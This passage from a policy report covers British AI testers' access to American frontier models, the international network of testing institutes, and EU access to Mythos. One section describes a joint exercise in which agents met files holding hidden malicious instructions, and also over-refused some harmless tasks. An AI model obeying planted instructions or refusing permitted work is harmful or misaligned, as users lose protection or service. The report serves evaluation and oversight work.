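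The task force called this process "not optional" and a national security obligation. But it did not define an incident, name the office that should receive reports, specify any penalty or cite a law. It pointed instead to its own creation and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the accord signed ten days earlier. The legal basis for a compulsory duty is therefore unclear, since the accord was voluntary and none of the four layers Mascellino describes is a duty to report incidents to the government. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, nevertheless called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

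On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

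Michael is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the US government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could affect British testing, because AISI looks for jailbreaks and reports them to developers. If the system covers jailbreaks found by outside testers, the US government would learn of AISI's findings through the companies.

### No evidence that the accord or the statement caused the reversal

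The Telegraph's story appeared 12 days after the accord and two days after the task force's statement. Reuters mentioned the statement in its report on the reversal and suggested that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements might be weakening. It described the change on British testing as a softer stance on international safety efforts, but did not claim that the accord or the statement had led the White House to drop its request.

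The task force was demanding more from the companies, while the reversal gave them more freedom to decide who tested their models. Both could reflect greater concern about safety after a summer of incidents, but the White House could also have dropped the request to end an argument with an ally. Narayan's lobbying is the only specific cause of the reversal given in the published accounts.

ONCD kept an important role in policy toward the companies. Stan reports that its head, Sean Cairncross, and Clayton will run a working group on the accord. The office that reportedly asked the companies to withhold models from AISI will therefore be in regular contact with them about safety, and could bring up British access again.

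### What AISI received after the reversal

Several major models have come out since 11 October, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4. Some are more useful than others for judging whether the reversal changed anything.

| Model | What early access would show | What is known about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI kept up its earlier practice | AISI had tested it with cyber safeguards off by 1 December; the dates and length of access are unclear |
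| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic had resumed early access for its strongest models | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 | The restored access included Google, as Butcher reported | Unclear |

The best evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results for the model on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. The model solved the range in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

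OpenAI was therefore still giving AISI a version that ordinary customers could not use. But AISI's summary does not give the date when access began, so AISI could have tested the model before the launch, after it, or both. The results also cover GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released months earlier, so their publication in December is weak evidence of when the testing took place.

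Even proof of early access to GPT-6.2 Astra would be weak evidence that the reversal had changed anything, because AISI had also been given early access to GPT-6 Astra in September, before the reversal. Mythos 5.2 is a better test because AISI did not receive its predecessor. Access to Mythos 5.2 before launch, with the safeguards off and enough time for AISI to run its cyber ranges, would be good evidence that Anthropic had returned to its earlier practice. A few days of access to Fable 5.2 with its public safeguards on would be much weaker evidence, because filters had hidden most of Fable 5.1's hacking ability from its users.

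Access to Gemini 4 would be harder to interpret. Google had given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro late and Gemini 3 early, well before the September request, so late access to Gemini 4 could be due to Google's own launch schedule. Early access would show only that the White House wasn't preventing it, unless the September request had applied to Google.

It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Butcher describes the reversal as restoring access to unreleased models, but Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations, so AISI may have needed a separate agreement to get it.

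AISI's Zero Energy results include no Anthropic model. This is only weak evidence that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, because the institute keeps much of its research private and may have left the model out for other reasons. If AISI got the model later, testing it could still help British officials understand how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

### Narayan's speech on AI security

The British government planned a tougher message to the companies as it was regaining access to their models. Narayan was due to give a speech in London on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report. Butcher's preview, which drew on the Telegraph and The Guardian, said the minister would warn that the leading AI companies had to strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had told the same companies to regulate themselves.

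Narayan was also expected to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before Parliament. The amendments would tighten the rules requiring companies that run critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The government planned to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyber attacks, and to have the National Cyber Security Centre give businesses more help against attackers who use AI.

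As Butcher describes them, the amendments would mainly help Britain learn about attacks after they happen. They concern operators of services such as power and water, whereas the American task force's statement was aimed at the companies that build the models. A British power company would have to report an attack on its systems, but OpenAI or Anthropic would not have to let AISI test the model that made the attack possible.

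The plan to defend government departments with frontier AI would also make Britain more dependent on American suppliers. If Washington again restricted foreign use of a model, as it did in June, those departments could lose a defensive tool at the same time as AISI lost the ability to test it.

Butcher expected the speech to put Britain "at loggerheads" with Washington over regulation and called the return of access a "big win". He also wrote that the return gave Britain renewed "oversight" of new AI capabilities. "Oversight" overstates AISI's position, since AISI has no power over developers.

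### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham followed up the G20 pledge made at the United Nations with a more specific proposal, calling on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

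The compact's value to AISI would depend on what counts as an independent check. If countries agreed that government institutes should be able to test models developed abroad, the compact could give AISI the international backing for early access that it lacks. But if a private auditor hired by the developer were enough, the American companies could satisfy that part of the compact by carrying out the White House accord. The United States is a G20 member and has leading developers under its jurisdiction, so a provision for government testing would need American support to make much difference to Britain.

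Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, a British business publication. AISI would then still depend on voluntary access during the negotiations, even if the White House made no further request to withhold a model.

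## What the episode meant for the international network of institutes

Britain coordinates a network of AI testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The September request had little direct effect on the network because its joint work has not depended on early access to models. Members share testing methods, which they have mostly tried out on open models that anyone can download. The request was a bigger problem for Britain's standing among the members and for what AISI could pass on to them.

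### How the network began

The US Commerce and State Departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the American institute was the first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch.

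The members agreed to work together on safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be transparent and reproducible, among other criteria. Governments and philanthropic funders committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent.

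NIST's account of the network's launch includes no promise to give other members early access to models. The day before the launch, the American and British institutes had published their test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had done as a pair rather than through the network.

The US also announced the TRAINS Taskforce at the launch. From the start, then, the US had a purely American group for its most sensitive testing and used the network to work on common methods.

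### What the members tested together

The network ran three joint exercises in its first nine months.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (both open) | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking tasks |
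| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | One open and one closed model for leaks and fraud; two open models for hacking | Agent tasks, partly in nine languages |

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test and got different scores, including 89.9% for Singapore's institute and 96.4% for the American one. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that the gap came from how their software read the answers and how much text they let the model write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the American institute got 82.7 by giving the model detailed instructions and having it reason step by step, while the British institute got 73.3 with basic instructions, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

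These differences are a problem for any government that relies on another country's tests. A minister comparing a British report on one model with an American report on another could see a ten-point gap in scores and conclude that one model is more capable, when the gap came from the testing methods.

For the second exercise, members produced 6,000 translated prompts and tested whether automated graders could judge the answers. The graders' results looked similar across most languages, but reviewers who knew the languages found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which less training data may be available, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members also found that using AISI's Inspect software for all the hacking tests saved time.

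The third exercise was the largest. Its tests for leaks and fraud alone used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others were innocent but led it to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. The closed model behaved acceptably in at most about 57% of tasks in any one language, and the open model in at most about 35%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some of the failures were not dangerous, because on some tasks an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

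Two other language models graded the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being too lenient. In the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

All the models the network named were open. It withheld the names of the closed ones, but Seah and colleagues cite the developers' statements about the languages those models support. This suggests that the models were already on the market. AISI didn't mention early access in its account either.

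American involvement shrank over the three exercises. The US helped lead the pilot, contributed only input and analysis to the hacking tests in February 2025, and was not among the listed participants in July. According to the Australian government, American representatives did attend the directors' meeting held alongside the third exercise, so the US had not left the network.

### A new name and a British coordinator

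CAISI hosted another meeting of the members in San Diego in early December 2025. On 9 December Britain announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and that the UK would coordinate it. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year.

Britain expected the coordinator role to let it help shape how countries measure AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement gave the coordinator no authority over other members and no right to any developer's models. Britain's main job for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into written guidance.

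The US and Britain described the purpose of the network differently. Britain's Kanishka Narayan talked about making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It said CAISI would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

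The network's members could still agree on technical questions. In February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus. Members agreed, for example, that testers should set clear objectives, report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not agreed on how much information testers should share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit. The trade dispute had not stopped this work, although the technology deal between Britain and the US was paused at the time.

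The network completed its first best-practice guide around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside testers using existing question sets. It recommends defining exactly what to measure, avoiding tests on which the leading models all score near the top, and checking automated grading against human judgement on a sample. It also explains how to get the best performance from a model, since a poor prompt can hide an ability. Much of this builds on a draft guide from NIST, so American methods strongly influence the network even under British coordination.

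The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, agent tests, human uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave. AISI used these methods in much of its most important work on unreleased models in 2026. A tester could follow the whole guide using models already on sale.

Three members published papers alongside it, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems, not just the models inside them. France advised testers with little money or time to first ask what decision their results would inform, then run light tests before deciding whether to test in more depth. Canada argued for openness about methods but said testers should withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

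### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The European Union is a large American ally but did not have Britain's arrangements. Its AI Office takes part in the network and helped run the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But Anthropic agreed to give access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office.

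Nobody in Europe outside Britain had been given early access to Mythos before it was offered to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to get ENISA access. At the end of that month, Anthropic told the Commission that the agency could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree how ENISA would use the model securely.

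On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not have Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

American export controls blocked foreign access for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation, so they explain only part of the delay. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations after the controls ended, which could explain more of it. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said how much of the delay was due to the US government and how much to their own negotiations.

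OpenAI was quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Before release, for tests of Fable 5's safeguards | About three months after release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not before release | No access by 10 September |
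| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Within about a week of release |

AISI's advantage over ENISA was therefore mainly timing. If the September request had lasted and companies had understood it as a ban on sharing models before release, AISI would have been in much the same position as ENISA.

The comparison is also relevant to whether governments should make testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which became enforceable on 2 August. The Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. Britain had no such law and usually got models sooner. This is only weak evidence for the voluntary approach, because the EU duties were enforceable for less than six weeks of ENISA's wait. The Commission has not said whether the duties influenced Anthropic.

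It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the model's cyber filters were on, the agency would have learned much less about the model's hacking ability than AISI can with them off.

The Commission and ENISA plan a more regular system of access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The Next Web reported that the AI Office began enforcing the new rules with 36 people, which is a small team for examining several frontier models a year.

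It is unclear whether the network's other members have had regular early access to models. Canada, Japan or Singapore could have private arrangements with developers, as Britain did before it began publishing results.

### Does the network depend on American consent?

If the US government wanted to keep the network away from the most capable models, the other members could probably do little to stop it. American companies make most of the leading closed models, and in June the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two of them in one evening. The US also founded the network, was its first chair and supplied much of the material for its first guide.

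But the network can do a great deal without those models. It completed its largest exercise without the US among the listed participants. Its main testing tools, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore. Its work on languages depends more on native speakers than on early access, and the network has repeatedly found that automated graders need human checking.

American officials may suspect that the group is a way to govern American technology from abroad, in line with Keegan McBride's argument. The group's published work gives them little reason for that suspicion, because none of it is known to have used an unreleased American model.

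Members that rely on public models may draw lessons about method that go out of date. In the July 2025 exercise, doubling the limit on each hacking attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. AISI warned at the time that this might not hold for more capable models. Less than a year later, on a much longer task, it found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens. A member that had adopted the lower limit as a general rule would have badly underestimated the new model.

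Testers can learn this kind of lesson after a model's release, provided they get access soon afterwards and without the model's filters. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to the network's methods. Losing all access to restricted models such as Mythos 5.1 would be more serious, because those models have no public version with the same abilities. The loss would matter most for the network's next guidance, which is due to focus particularly on agents.

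Access alone would not be enough either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outside evaluators produce useful results once companies give them access. The network's guidance is meant to answer part of that question and is as useful to an American auditor as to a foreign government.

### What Britain could pass on

AISI could never have given the other members everything it learned from early access. Companies expect it to protect their secrets, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and firms. Canada's advice on withholding jailbreaks and dangerous datasets would also rule out sharing some of the most sensitive findings. None of the network's published accounts describes AISI giving the whole group its results on a model before launch.

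Other countries did get AISI's published work and the practical experience of its staff. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, governments such as Canada's or Kenya's could read an independent assessment of what the model could do to a company network. But neither AISI nor ENISA had Mythos 5.1 by 10 September, so other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and its chosen testers published, unless the US government told them more in private.

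The main harm to third countries is probably that they could lose the warning British access gave them, since most had no early access of their own. The loss would matter most to countries that cannot afford their own cyber ranges, and less to the EU if its testing platform works.

A long exclusion would also have weakened Britain's standing in the network. It can serve as coordinator without access to new models, but other members have more reason to follow its advice if AISI has recently tested the most capable ones. AISI's detailed findings on GPT-6 Astra, published four days after Politico reported the request, limited the damage.

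The October reversal helped Britain more than it helped the network. The change The Straits Times reported applied only to AISI and gave ENISA and the other members no new access.

### Other governments and the Paris Call

No other member of the network is known to have commented publicly on the request. This may only mean that they saw it as a matter between Washington and London, or that they did not want to provoke the United States, whose companies make the models.

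On 21 September, three days before Politico reported the request, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France, a member of the network, did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

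France took the lead on a milder text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups also signed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The signatories left the declaration open for others to join.

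Signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak.

Britain was not an original signatory either, although it was already planning its own international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Only two of the network's ten members, Canada and France, signed in their own right, so the call was not a joint position of the network.

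OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies named in the September request, did sign. But if the White House again asked them to withhold a model from AISI, the words "where appropriate" would let them hire a private American tester and still say they had kept their promise.
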